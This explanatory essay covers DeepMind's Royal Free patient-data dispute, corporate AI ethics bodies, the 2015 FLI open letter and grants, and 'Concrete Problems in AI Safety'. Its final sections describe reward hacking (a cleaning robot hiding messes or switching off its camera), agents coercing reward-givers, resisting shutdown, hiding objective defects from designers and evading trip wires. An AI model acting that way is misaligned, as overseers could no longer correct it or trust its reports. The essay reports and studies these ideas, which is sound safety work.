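A patient's usual creatinine level is the lowest result from the past week or, if there is none, the median of the past year's results. The app sends an alert when the ratio of the current level to the usual level is 1.5 or more, and ratios of 2 and 3 mark more serious stages. A patient whose creatinine rises from 80 to 130 micromoles per litre has a ratio of about 1.6, so the app would alert a doctor. DeepMind contributed by delivering the alert quickly and showing the patient's history alongside it. The formula needs at most a year of creatinine results, so most of the five years of data was used only to display patients' histories.

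The agreement allowed much more than this app. It covered tools for "a range of diagnoses and organ systems" and a planned analytics service called Patient Rescue, and it did not rule out machine learning. In October 2015 DeepMind applied for ethical approval to predict kidney injury and general deterioration with machine learning, and an NHS committee granted it the next month. Google and DeepMind later told the court that they had not pursued the project. In a statement quoted in a letter by the privacy campaigners medConfidential (2017), DeepMind also said that any research would have required a separate collaboration agreement. The documents show that DeepMind planned to use machine learning, but not that it ever did so on the Royal Free records. DeepMind later trained a model to predict kidney injury on de-identified records of American veterans instead.

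The number of records DeepMind used in testing is also uncertain. Its engineers designed the app with made-up data and then tested it with real patients' records. Google's witness put the number of patients at 200 to 300, while the claimant's lawyers said 1.6 million, citing a letter from the regulator. The Court of Appeal did not need to decide which figure was right. The two sides may have been counting different things, since a system can store everyone's records while testers look at only a few hundred.

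### The critique and DeepMind's reply

*Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017) focused on the legal basis for the transfer. NHS staff treating a patient may share that patient's records without asking, because they can assume consent to "direct care". The trust and DeepMind relied on this rule for the whole dataset. But the trust said that kidney injury affected about one in six inpatients, and the records also included people who had never had the relevant blood test, had left the hospital years earlier or had died. For uses other than direct care, the law allowed the health secretary to approve sharing without consent, but the trust had not used this procedure.

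Powles and Hodson suggested that DeepMind could have waited to fetch a patient's history until that patient had the blood test. They also pointed to DeepMind's research with Moorfields Eye Hospital, which supplied a million anonymised eye scans under a published research plan. DeepMind could evidently work within stricter rules, at least for research that didn't need patients' names.

Powles and Hodson's wider complaint was about power. DeepMind promised publicly that it would never link the records to Google accounts, but the agreement contained no such restriction. They compared the public's position to that of someone questioned through a one-way mirror. They also feared that early access to NHS data would give one company a lead in medical AI that later competitors could not overcome.

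Dominic King, DeepMind's clinical lead, and five colleagues sent the journal a letter in May 2017 alleging 37 factual errors and unsupported statements. The journal's editor published it the following year in Kun (2018), *Editorial DeepMind*. The letter argued that a hospital cannot know in advance who will be admitted or which part of a patient's history will matter. Powles and Hodson had given broken bones as an example of irrelevant data, and the letter replied that a quarter of elderly patients with a hip fracture develop acute kidney injury. It added that direct care is a relationship between a patient and a clinician, and that a company storing records for the hospital does not need such a relationship, just as the supplier of a family doctor's software does not.

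This is a good defence of a working alert system, which has to hold records of people who are not yet ill, but it is weaker for the period before February 2017, when DeepMind already held the whole dataset and staff were not yet using Streams in routine care. It also does not justify the breadth of the original agreement. On that point, the letter noted that new contracts had replaced that agreement, as Powles and Hodson had acknowledged.

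### The regulator and the courts

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, announced its decision on 3 July 2017. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the trust had broken the Data Protection Act, partly because patients "would not have reasonably expected" this use of their records. medConfidential's *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law* (2017) listed breaches of four data protection principles. The ICO could fine an organisation up to £500,000, but it only asked the trust to sign a set of commitments, and it allowed Streams to continue.

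The ICO ruled against the trust because it regarded DeepMind as a data processor, a contractor acting on the trust's instructions. The law firm A&O Shearman highlighted this point in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*. Powles and Hodson had argued that DeepMind had enough discretion to share legal responsibility. The ICO rejected that argument but upheld their main objection.

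In DeepMind's response, *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) wrote that the company had thought of its work as technology for clinicians rather than something accountable to patients and the public, and said "We got that wrong". They also called it a mistake not to have publicised the work in 2015. They did not concede that DeepMind itself had broken the law.

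Lawyers commissioned by the trust concluded in 2018 that the tests had not breached its duty of confidence to patients. The National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of NHS records, did not accept that testing counted as direct care. The ICO's *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* also criticised the lawyers for relying on the clinician's conscience instead of the patient's expectations. But the ICO accepted that safe testing had required large volumes of data, and it closed the case. That concession weakens the criticism that the dataset was far too large, but does not affect the complaint that patients should have been told.

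Andrew Prismall, a former patient, tried twice to sue on behalf of all 1.6 million people. He dropped the first claim, under data protection law, after the Supreme Court ruled in another case against Google that each person had to prove individual damage. In 2022 he sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information. English law required everyone he represented to have the same interest, so he had to argue the case of the patient with the weakest claim. That could be someone who had made one short visit and whose record held only trivial facts they had already made public. The High Court found in 2023 that such a person had no realistic prospect of winning, and the Court of Appeal agreed in December 2024.

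The judges said they were not deciding whether individual patients had valid claims. In *Representative actions for mis-use of private information*, a lawyer's commentary, Evans (2024) concludes that a claim reduced to what all the claimants share may be too weak to succeed. Google's victory therefore depended on the form of the lawsuit and does not show that the transfer was lawful.

### What the ethics bodies covered

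When DeepMind announced Streams in February 2016, it also appointed a panel of nine prominent people from technology and medicine to review its health work. Suleyman and King later stressed that the appointments came before any criticism in the press. Powles and Hodson doubted that members chosen by DeepMind would denounce its main partnership. The panel published two annual reports, which the ethics board of 2014 never did.

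Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016 to study good practice and discuss AI with the public. Its first co-chairs were Eric Horvitz, who had commissioned the AAAI panel, and Suleyman. Civil rights groups soon joined, as did OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre in Oxford.

The Partnership's work covered both concerns. In 2019 it listed ten requirements that American courts should consider before using criminal risk scores any further, and reported that existing practice largely failed to meet them. Its research director, Peter Eckersley, wrote the paper on impossibility theorems and AI objectives. He and Carroll Wainwright also built SafeLife, a simulated world that tests whether a program can complete a task without needlessly damaging its surroundings. In 2020 the Partnership launched the AI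 Incident Database.

DeepMind Ethics & Society started in October 2017, three months after the ICO's decision. SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google’s DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) reported that the unit had eight staff and planned to triple that number within a year. According to Gizmodo, its topics included the economic effects of AI, "managing AI risk" and the values that AI should follow. Its outside advisers included the economist Diane Coyle, Bostrom, and Edward Felten, a computer scientist who works on technology policy.

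Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019. Piper (2019), in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, reported that its eight members were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as unequal outcomes from algorithms, military uses and the use of AI by authoritarian states. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Others objected to the inclusion of the head of a drone company. Google cancelled the council after little more than a week.

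| Body | Near-term questions | Long-run questions | Power over the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board (2014) | None known | Control of any AGI | Large, if the reported contract is accurate |
| Health reviewers (2016) | Patient data, safety and public trust | None | Could inspect and publish, but not forbid |
| Partnership on AI (2016) | Fairness, work, risk scores, failures in use | Some research on safe objectives | None over members |
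| DeepMind Ethics & Society (2017) | Fairness, privacy, economic effects | AI risk and the values AI should follow | None known |
| Google's advisory council (2019) | Face recognition, fairness, military use | None announced | Advice only |

The only ethics body reported to have power over a company's technology was set up for AGI, a technology that did not exist. The bodies that dealt with existing products could advise or publish, but none could have stopped the Royal Free data transfer.

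### Why companies created them

Legassick and Harding (2017), in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, gave the companies' usual reason for setting up ethics bodies, that technologists must take responsibility for the effects of what they build. The 2014 board gives this explanation some support. DeepMind's founders reportedly bargained for the board before any public scandal and then kept it secret, so it could not have done much for their reputation. But it would have protected their control over their work, which is another possible motive.

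There is written evidence of a concern for reputation, but it comes from the hospital. In January 2016 the trust and DeepMind signed a memorandum on their future collaboration, which became public only after a freedom of information request. The memorandum lists "reputational gain" from an alliance with DeepMind among the trust's reasons. In Powles and Hodson's reading, DeepMind mainly wanted data for machine learning research and a place to test its products. The document shows commercial and scientific aims beyond kidney alerts, but DeepMind could have had those aims and still been sincerely concerned for patients.

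Recruitment probably mattered too, because machine learning researchers were scarce and could choose their employers. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract after thousands of employees protested, and staff opposition helped end the advisory council. These events show that employees had influence, but they are not direct evidence that Google created ethics bodies to attract or keep them.

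Critics suspected that companies set up ethics bodies mainly to avoid regulation, a practice they called ethics washing. In *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), Ben Wagner argued that companies and governments were using talk of ethics in place of binding rules and human rights. He proposed conditions for a serious ethics process, including outside participation, independent oversight, open decisions and a clear statement of what happens when ethical commitments conflict with the law. DeepMind's 2014 board appears to fail the condition of openness. The health reviewers did better because they worked in public, but DeepMind had chosen them.

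The Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler extended the criticism to research funding in *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* (2019). One of his examples was a grant programme for fairness research to which Amazon and the US National Science Foundation had each promised up to $10 million. Benkler feared that companies would influence which questions researchers asked about their products, and he wanted governments to fund independent work. His argument concerns near-term research, where questions acceptable to a sponsor could crowd out others.

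Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, made the accusation in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019). He came to believe that technology companies promoted AI ethics to head off legal restrictions on products such as face recognition. He had seen first-hand how academics worked with companies and funders, but not what the companies discussed internally, so he mostly inferred their intentions from what they paid for and which laws they opposed.

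In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies with tobacco firms, which had funded research to create doubt about the dangers of smoking. They found that at four leading universities, more than half of the AI academics whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. This is evidence of widespread dependence, but it does not show that the money changed anyone's results. The comparison with tobacco is weaker on that point because historians have the tobacco companies' internal papers, released through lawsuits, and nothing equivalent exists for AI ethics.

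Elettra Bietti replied to both sides in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020). She agreed that companies used ethical language to make themselves look acceptable. But she argued that critics who dismissed ethics altogether made the same mistake as the companies, since both reduced moral philosophy to advisory boards and lists of principles. Anyone who says that a hospital should have asked its patients, or that a company has too much power, is already making a moral argument. Her reply defends the practice of ethical inquiry but gives no reason to trust a particular board.

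Companies' ethics bodies did not stop European regulators, whatever the companies intended. The ICO acted against the Royal Free while DeepMind's reviewers were in place, and the European Union later passed its AI Act. The bodies may still have delayed or softened some rules, but showing that would require evidence of what legislators would have done without them.

### Shared staff and attention

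Ethics & Society is one of the few cases in which work on fairness and work on the risks of more capable AI clearly drew on the same staff, of whom there were eight. DeepMind did not publish how it divided the work. A separate team did the company's technical research on AGI safety. That team was growing in the same years, so there is no sign that the new unit shrank it. The health work relied largely on clinicians and app developers, few of whom would have moved into safety research.

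There was also a modest link in the other direction, as the hospital dispute, which concerned a phone app, renewed public scrutiny of a board meant to control AGI. When DeepMind launched Ethics & Society after the dispute, Gizmodo asked again what had become of that board, which had been promised in 2014.

### The bodies by 2026

In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google's new health division, and the reviewers' panel closed. Critics saw the move as breaking DeepMind's promise to keep the hospital data separate from Google, although hospitals still had to agree to new contracts. DeepMind later dropped the Ethics & Society name and continued its ethics research in other teams. Google did not revive its external council.

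The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused DeepMind's request for a more independent legal structure, which the founders had wanted partly to prevent any single company from controlling a powerful AI. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023. Internal groups now provide oversight, including a council on AGI safety led by Legg.

The Partnership on AI has lasted longest. The digital rights organisation Access Now resigned in 2020, saying it had found no sign that membership changed how companies behaved. The Partnership later published guidance on releasing large general-purpose models in 2023 and a report on detecting failures in AI agents in 2025.

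Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons and removed that promise in February 2025. Alex Turner, a researcher known for work on whether advanced AI would seek power, left Google DeepMind in 2026 over the military use of its models. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he writes that he asked senior colleagues and well-known researchers to defend the company's commitment against autonomous weapons, and that nearly all declined. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, claims that Hassabis sold DeepMind on the condition that its technology would not be put to military use. Outsiders cannot check what the condition was without the 2014 contract. Turner's background was in long-run safety research, but the decision he tried to prevent concerned systems that Google already had.

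## The 2015 open letter on AI research and its grants

The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation in Boston that works on large-scale risks, hosted a conference on both near-term and long-run questions about AI. DeepMind's three founders, who had sold the company to Google a year earlier, helped organise it. The conference led to the 2015 open letter, which thousands of people signed, and to 37 research grants. The donors worried mainly about the long run, but many of the grants went to near-term projects.

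### The conference and the letter

The participants met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organising committee included Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had led the 2009 AAAI panel, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a session on AI's effects on the economy, one on the law on self-driving cars and military systems, one on how and when people might create human-level AI, and one on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Elon Musk attended, as did economists, lawyers and two veterans of machine ethics, James Moor and Wendell Wallach. No session was about discrimination by software, although Hardt and Barocas had held their fairness workshop in Montreal the month before.

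The institute published the open letter on 11 January. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by then, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. The total later passed 11,000. The signatories included the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Oren Etzioni, later a sceptic.

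The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), calls for research to make increasingly capable AI "robust and beneficial" and adds that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not mention superintelligence or extinction, which made it easy to sign. A signature therefore shows that the signer supported some kind of safety research, but not whether they expected AI to surpass people.

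### The research priorities paper

A longer, more specific document accompanied the letter. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) published it in AI Magazine as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Daniel Dewey worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was president of the Future of Life Institute.

The short-term list has three parts. The first is economics, including which jobs machines will take over and when, and what policies would help people who lose work. Race and gender come up only once, in a remark about who might lose most from automation. The second part is law and ethics, including liability for self-driving cars, privacy, and whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law. The third is computer science, with four problems that reappear in harder form in the long-term list.

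| Problem | What researchers need to find out | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Whether the system meets its formal requirements | Proving that a self-driving car obeys its safety rules | Proving that a system stays safe after rewriting itself |
| Validity | Whether those requirements are the right ones | A robot vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt and collects it again | A system that takes control of its own reward signal |
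| Security | Whether attackers can manipulate it | Keeping hackers out | Containing a system that may itself be the attacker |
| Control | Whether people can correct it while it runs | Passing the steering from car to driver | Building a system that lets people switch it off |

A proof that a system is safe has the form

if the environment satisfies φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies ψ

where φ stands for the designer's assumptions and ψ for the requirements. Such a system can still do harm in two ways. The assumptions may be false, or the requirements may be wrong. The X-ray networks rested on a false assumption and the care algorithm had the wrong requirement, although neither came with a proof. The vacuum cleaner in the table also has the wrong requirement. If its task is to collect as much dirt as possible, it does best by emptying its container onto the floor and starting again.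 Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a stated objective in a way the designers did not intend. Russell and colleagues pointed out that nobody can prove a requirement correct, because no formal definition of "beneficial" exists to check it against.

Systems that learn are harder to verify than ordinary software. The guarantees that theorists can offer usually have the form

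P(error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where ε is the highest error rate that the designer will accept, and δ is the chance of exceeding it because the training examples happened to be unrepresentative. Most of these guarantees hold only if every example, past and future, comes from the same source. Even then, a designer may need an impractical number of examples.

Self-rewriting systems pose a further difficulty. Suppose a program installs a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version will also act on proofs, so the old one has to show that anything its successor proves safe is safe. If both use the same proof system, that system must prove its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent system strong enough to express basic arithmetic. Russell and colleagues did not know whether researchers could find a way around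 this obstacle.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" presents four problems (verification, validity, security and control) as the link between its short-term and long-term research lists. The link is convincing for verification and validity, because better methods for proving that small components are safe would help with any larger system built from them, and wrong requirements cause trouble however capable the system is. It is weaker for control, because a car that hands the steering to its driver has no reason to prevent the handover. The long-term worry, which follows from Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, is that a system would resist being switched off, and research on tired or distracted drivers does little to address it.

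Russell and colleagues justified the long-term list by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. They also recalled that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Eminent sceptics can be wrong, as Rutherford was, but many AI forecasts have also been too optimistic. The insurance argument supports spending something on long-run research, but it does not help a funder divide a budget between the two lists, because insurers know roughly how often houses burn and nobody knew how likely human-level AI was.

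### Where the money went

On 15 January Musk pledged $10 million for research. He gave the letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". CSER (2015) reported that most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and policy.

The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), was more explicit about the long run than the letter. It warned that creating human-level or superhuman AI might be the last event in human history, and it gave priority to research that would keep AI beneficial "even if it comes to greatly supersede current capabilities". Near-term projects could also get priority if their results were likely to be important first steps towards long-term solutions.

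Musk's donation covered $6 million of the first round. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had recently made AI risk a priority, added $1,186,000 because promising proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) put the total at $7.1 million for 37 teams. The institute's later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million, perhaps because some grants ended up smaller than planned.

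The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* summarizes every project, so a rough count is possible. In the table below, a grant is near-term if its summary discusses only systems in use or under development in 2015, or their legal and economic effects. It is long-run if the summary centres on AI that matches or surpasses people, rewrites itself, or does work too complex for people to judge unaided. "Both" means the summary covers both kinds of AI, or AI in general.

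| Group | Grants | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term | 16 | Robots that explain their actions; human control of weapons; legal liability; attacks on machine learning |
| Long-run | 14 | Forecasts of human-level AI; paths to superintelligence; systems that accept correction |
| Both | 7 | A code of ethics for AI research; programs that make moral judgements |

Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, Michael Webb's study of tax policy on the way to a fully automated economy counts as long-run, although economics is on the paper's short-term list. Reclassifying a few such cases would still leave neither kind of research dominant.

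Michael Wellman's project on automated trading clearly addressed a near-term problem. Programs already made most trades in many markets, faster than a person could react. His team proposed to simulate markets full of such programs, search for weaknesses that a trader could exploit, and use the results to design better market rules.

Ramana Kumar worked on programs that rewrite themselves. Other researchers had found partial ways around Gödel's theorem, but only in theory. He planned to build simple programs that used these methods to find out what went wrong in practice.

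Owain Evans's project belongs in both groups. Algorithms that infer people's preferences from their choices usually assume that people choose as well as possible, so they would infer that someone who keeps putting off a task doesn't want to do it. Evans proposed algorithms that allow for procrastination and poor planning, and he intended to compare the inferred preferences with people's own judgements about what they prefer. He also wanted to examine whether an AI could learn all of human values this way.

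Long-run work may have received a larger share of the money than of the number of grants. The biggest grant, $1.5 million, was more than a fifth of the total and went to Bostrom for an AI policy research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge. Other long-run grants were much smaller. Katja Grace's forecasting project received $49,310, and Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, calculated that this and a smaller grant from Bostrom's institute would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

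None of the 37 grant summaries includes a plan to test whether a system treated racial groups or the sexes unequally. The programme funded near-term research on reliability, weapons, law and jobs, but not on algorithmic fairness. This is relevant to Kate Crawford's later complaint about money for long-run worries.

### The Asilomar Principles

The institute held its next large conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, the Californian resort where the AAAI panel had met. The participants agreed on 23 principles, which the institute published under three headings: five on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on "longer-term issues". The three headings mostly cover different subjects, whereas the same four problems had appeared in both of the 2015 paper's lists.

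One principle under ethics and values is that any autonomous system involved in a court's decision should give an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. COMPAS would probably have failed this test because its formula was secret. Under longer-term issues, the signatories agreed to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, to plan for catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and to put strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves. The two categories overlap somewhat, since the principle that highly autonomous systems should have goals aligned with human values is listed under ethics and values but also concerns long-term risk.

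The principles mentioned existential risk, which the 2015 letter had avoided, and many AI researchers signed them too. The subject had evidently become easier to raise in two years. The letter may have helped, but AI had also improved quickly in that time. In 2016, for example, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players.

### Why long-run donors paid for near-term work

These events can be read as people who worried about the long run expanding near-term research, or as the same people using near-term topics to make long-run ones respectable. The two readings can both be true, because the first is mainly about effects and the second about motives.

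The donors' statements support the second reading. Open Philanthropy paid its share from a programme on global catastrophic risks. It valued the competition as the first to seek mainstream academic work on AI risk, and it wanted academics to be willing to do more afterwards. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its annual report that it was "delighted to have helped the beneficial AI movement go mainstream". *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, looked forward to another year of "AI risk concerns going mainstream". Musk treated the signatures on a mild letter as an endorsement of AI safety.

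However, the organisers were open about this aim. The long-term list was in the paper attached to the letter, and the call for proposals stated which projects would have priority. Open Philanthropy also had a scientific reason to support varied work, since it thought it was too early to know which research would matter once AI became dangerous.

Researchers who won near-term grants described their work in near-term language. In her summary, Heather Roff called the relationship between AI and weapons "a pressing issue now". Manuela Veloso, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the chance to make robots more transparent. The Future of Life Institute also addressed weapons outside the grants, reporting in its *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) that it had published a second open letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against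 such weapons, had already pointed out that the January letter's research list included questions about them.

The programme probably added fewer than 16 projects to near-term research. The institute said it wanted to fund work that conventional sources would not support, but Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the winners would have found money elsewhere. Open Philanthropy also found deep learning under-represented among the winners, possibly because pressure to keep budgets small had put off strong applicants. The following year, Dario Amodei, who had helped Open Philanthropy review the applications, co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which dealt directly with modern machine learning.

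The grants are also the clearest case so far in which near-term and long-run research competed for the same money. Nearly 300 teams applied and about one in eight succeeded, so the money for Wellman's trading study could have gone to a long-run applicant. But extra money from Open Philanthropy let the institute fund every proposal that the review panel considered among the strongest, so near-term projects are unlikely to have displaced long-run proposals that the panel rated highly. The rejected applications are confidential, so outsiders cannot check the panel's judgement.

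The institute soon stopped funding a mixture of near-term and long-run research. Its second round of grants, in 2018, gave $2 million to ten researchers for work on AGI safety, according to *Future of Life Institute*, an archived Wikipedia article. This fits the view that long-run safety was the main aim from the start, although near-term research had other funders by then.

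## "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and its use on present systems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) is the best-known attempt to study long-run dangers through ordinary AI systems. It lists five ways a system can do harm its designers did not intend and suggests experiments on each. Six machine learning researchers wrote it. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI, which had opened in December 2015. One of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants supported Christiano.

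### Why the paper set superintelligence aside

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, which Amodei and colleagues define as cases where a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and builds a system for it that produces harmful and unexpected results. This definition excludes deliberate misuse. Amodei and colleagues supported work on privacy, fairness, security and economic effects, but treated these as separate subjects that might overlap with theirs.

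Public discussion of accidents had mostly concerned superintelligent agents with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought accidents could be studied without such extreme cases, and that starting from them led to imprecise speculation. They expected accidents to matter more as AI improved, partly because of the promise of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, and partly because systems increasingly acted without a person's approval. A faulty program that runs an industrial plant can do more harm than a faulty speech recogniser, because it can cause damage before anyone steps in.

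Amodei explained his interest in an interview that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*. At Baidu and Google he had worked on networks that were very accurate in familiar conditions but failed badly in unfamiliar ones, such as speech recognisers trained only on unaccented American voices. He also mentioned the "gorillas" label in Google Photos, so a well-known failure of deployed narrow AI helped motivate a paper that long-run researchers welcomed. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and found their work thought-provoking but too far from anything a researcher could test.

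Amodei had been in contact with long-run research for some years. According to Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he and Steinhardt joined Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) at a 2013 meeting with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Open Philanthropy also listed both men as scientific advisers while Amodei was still at Baidu. The restriction to present systems was therefore a choice of method. In the interview Conn published, Amodei told the interviewer, Seth Baum, that he differed from others in AI safety over tactics and was glad someone was thinking about the extreme scenarios.

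This choice won over some sceptics. Amodei recalled that Oren Etzioni had told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought that vagueness had put such people off, and that the paper gave them problems a researcher could work on. A White House report cited the paper that autumn. Karnofsky (2016) recommended it, in a post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, to anyone who wanted to judge how tractable the risks of advanced AI were. He disclosed that four of the six researchers were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy.

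The paper may also have drawn new people to the problems it described. Amodei said that several people had approached him about working on them since he moved to OpenAI that summer, and that too few researchers had been working on them a year earlier. Some of his colleagues preferred to work on fairness or economic effects, and he had met nobody who thought that only one of these subjects deserved attention. His account suggests that several fields were growing at once, but he did not say what the newcomers would otherwise have worked on.

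### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues illustrated every problem with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

| Problem | What goes wrong | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective leaves out things that people care about | Knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going round it |
| Reward hacking | A trick satisfies the objective | Stops looking for messes |
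| Scalable oversight | Checking the right objective costs too much to do often | Throws away a phone because it cannot ask about every object |
| Safe exploration | The system does harm while it is still learning | Puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | Uses factory-strength chemicals in an office |

**Negative side effects.** A designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. A general penalty for changing the room is hard to define. If the robot loses points for every difference from the room's original state, it gains a reason to stop people from moving anything. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered comparing the room with what it would have been like if the robot had stood still. As a formula, this is

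score = task reward − λ × d(actual state, state if the robot had done nothing)

where d measures how different the two states are and λ sets how much the difference counts. The robot no longer loses points for changes that other people make. But standing still is not always harmless, for instance halfway through carrying a heavy box. The result also depends on how d describes the world, since a spinning fan can count either as a constant part of the room or as something that changes all the time. The Partnership on AI later built SafeLife to test methods for this problem.

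**Reward hacking.** Suppose an office has ten messes. A cleaning robot earns one point for each mess its camera cannot see at the end of the shift and, to save electricity, loses 0.1 points for each minute it works.

| Strategy | Minutes of work | Score | Messes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up all ten messes | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| Throw a rug over each mess | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Switch off the camera | 0 | 10 | 0 |

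A robot that can only clean will do what the designer wanted, but one that tries more strategies will discover that it can hide messes under the rug, and then that it can switch off its camera. Its score doubles from 5 to 10, while the number of messes it removes drops from ten to none. If the designer subtracts 20 points for switching off the camera, hiding messes under the rug becomes the highest-scoring strategy. A cap on the score would at best make the robot indifferent between the three strategies.

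The score had looked reasonable because, if a robot only cleans, the number of messes that leave its view equals the number it removes. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once someone makes it a target. Unlike the hospital software that predicted cost instead of need, the robot can make the proxy diverge from the real goal through its own actions.

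Amodei and colleagues also gave real examples. An evolutionary program meant to design a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Game-playing programs had won by exploiting glitches. Designers could usually correct such faults in simple systems with little effort. Amodei and colleagues worried more about agents that act over long periods, and about cases where a person supplies the reward, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce that person. The paper comes closest to Bostrom's fears here. One defence they suggested is a trip wire, a deliberate loophole that raises an alarm when the system uses it.

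**Scalable oversight.** The right objective for an office-cleaning robot might be how pleased an employee would be after inspecting the office for several hours. Nobody has time to do that after every shift, so the designer must rely on signs that are quick to check, such as visible dirt, which are easier for the robot to game. Amodei and colleagues proposed revealing the true reward on only a small share of occasions, perhaps one in ten, and having the system learn which signs predict it. Hiding dirt under a rug would then gain the robot little, because it would make visible dirt a worse predictor of the result of a thorough inspection. They suggested testing the idea on Atari games, with a program that could ask for its score only a few times.

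**Safe exploration.** A system that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Programmers can make a robot helicopter climb automatically when it gets too close to the ground. This approach works when they can list everything that might go wrong, which is unlikely for a system that runs a power grid. The paper's alternatives include practicing in simulation, learning from human demonstrations, and experimenting freely only where someone could still correct a mistake, such as high above the ground.

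**Distributional shift.** A system should either perform well in new conditions or detect that it is performing badly, and the chest X-ray networks that recognised hospitals show how it can fail to do both. One remedy is to give training examples different weights. If p₀(x) is how often an input x occurs in training and p\*(x) how often it occurs in use, each example counts

w(x) = p\*(x) / p₀(x)

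times. Suppose accented speech makes up 10% of a recogniser's training recordings and 50% of the speech it meets in use. Each accented recording then counts five times, and each of the others about 0.56 times. The method assumes that the correct answer for a given input stays the same, which nobody can check without labelled examples from the new setting. It also fails if the training recordings include no accented speech at all.

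### Whether the methods carry over to stronger systems

Amodei thought that the dangers Bostrom described were these same problems in a system more powerful than people. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called the five problems minor for the moment but important for future systems. If Amodei was right, researchers can study them in weak systems, where a failed remedy does little harm, find out which part failed and try again. Researchers who rely on theory alone cannot correct their mistakes this way. In Jeff Kaufman's *Superintelligence Risk Project*, the computer scientist Michael Littman worried that people concerned about AI risk drew conclusions that were consistent with one another but untested, so nobody could tell whether they were making progress.

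Researchers at MIRI accepted part of this argument. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) set out eight topics that overlapped considerably with the five problems, and they called the earlier list valuable. But they argued that a method must also work on systems far more capable than those of 2016. A method fails this requirement if it works only because the system doesn't know some fact or hasn't thought of some strategy. The designer's score in the office example has this weakness, because it works only while the robot doesn't know about the rug.

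Taylor and colleagues also expected stronger systems to fail in a new way. Designers who find a defect in a system's objective will want to repair it. A system that understands this has a reason to hide the defect, because its present objective is unlikely to be achieved once the designers replace it. Experiments on systems too weak to understand their designers would not reveal this behaviour. Amodei and colleagues had similarly conceded that a very capable agent might recognise trip wires and avoid them while causing harm in less obvious ways.

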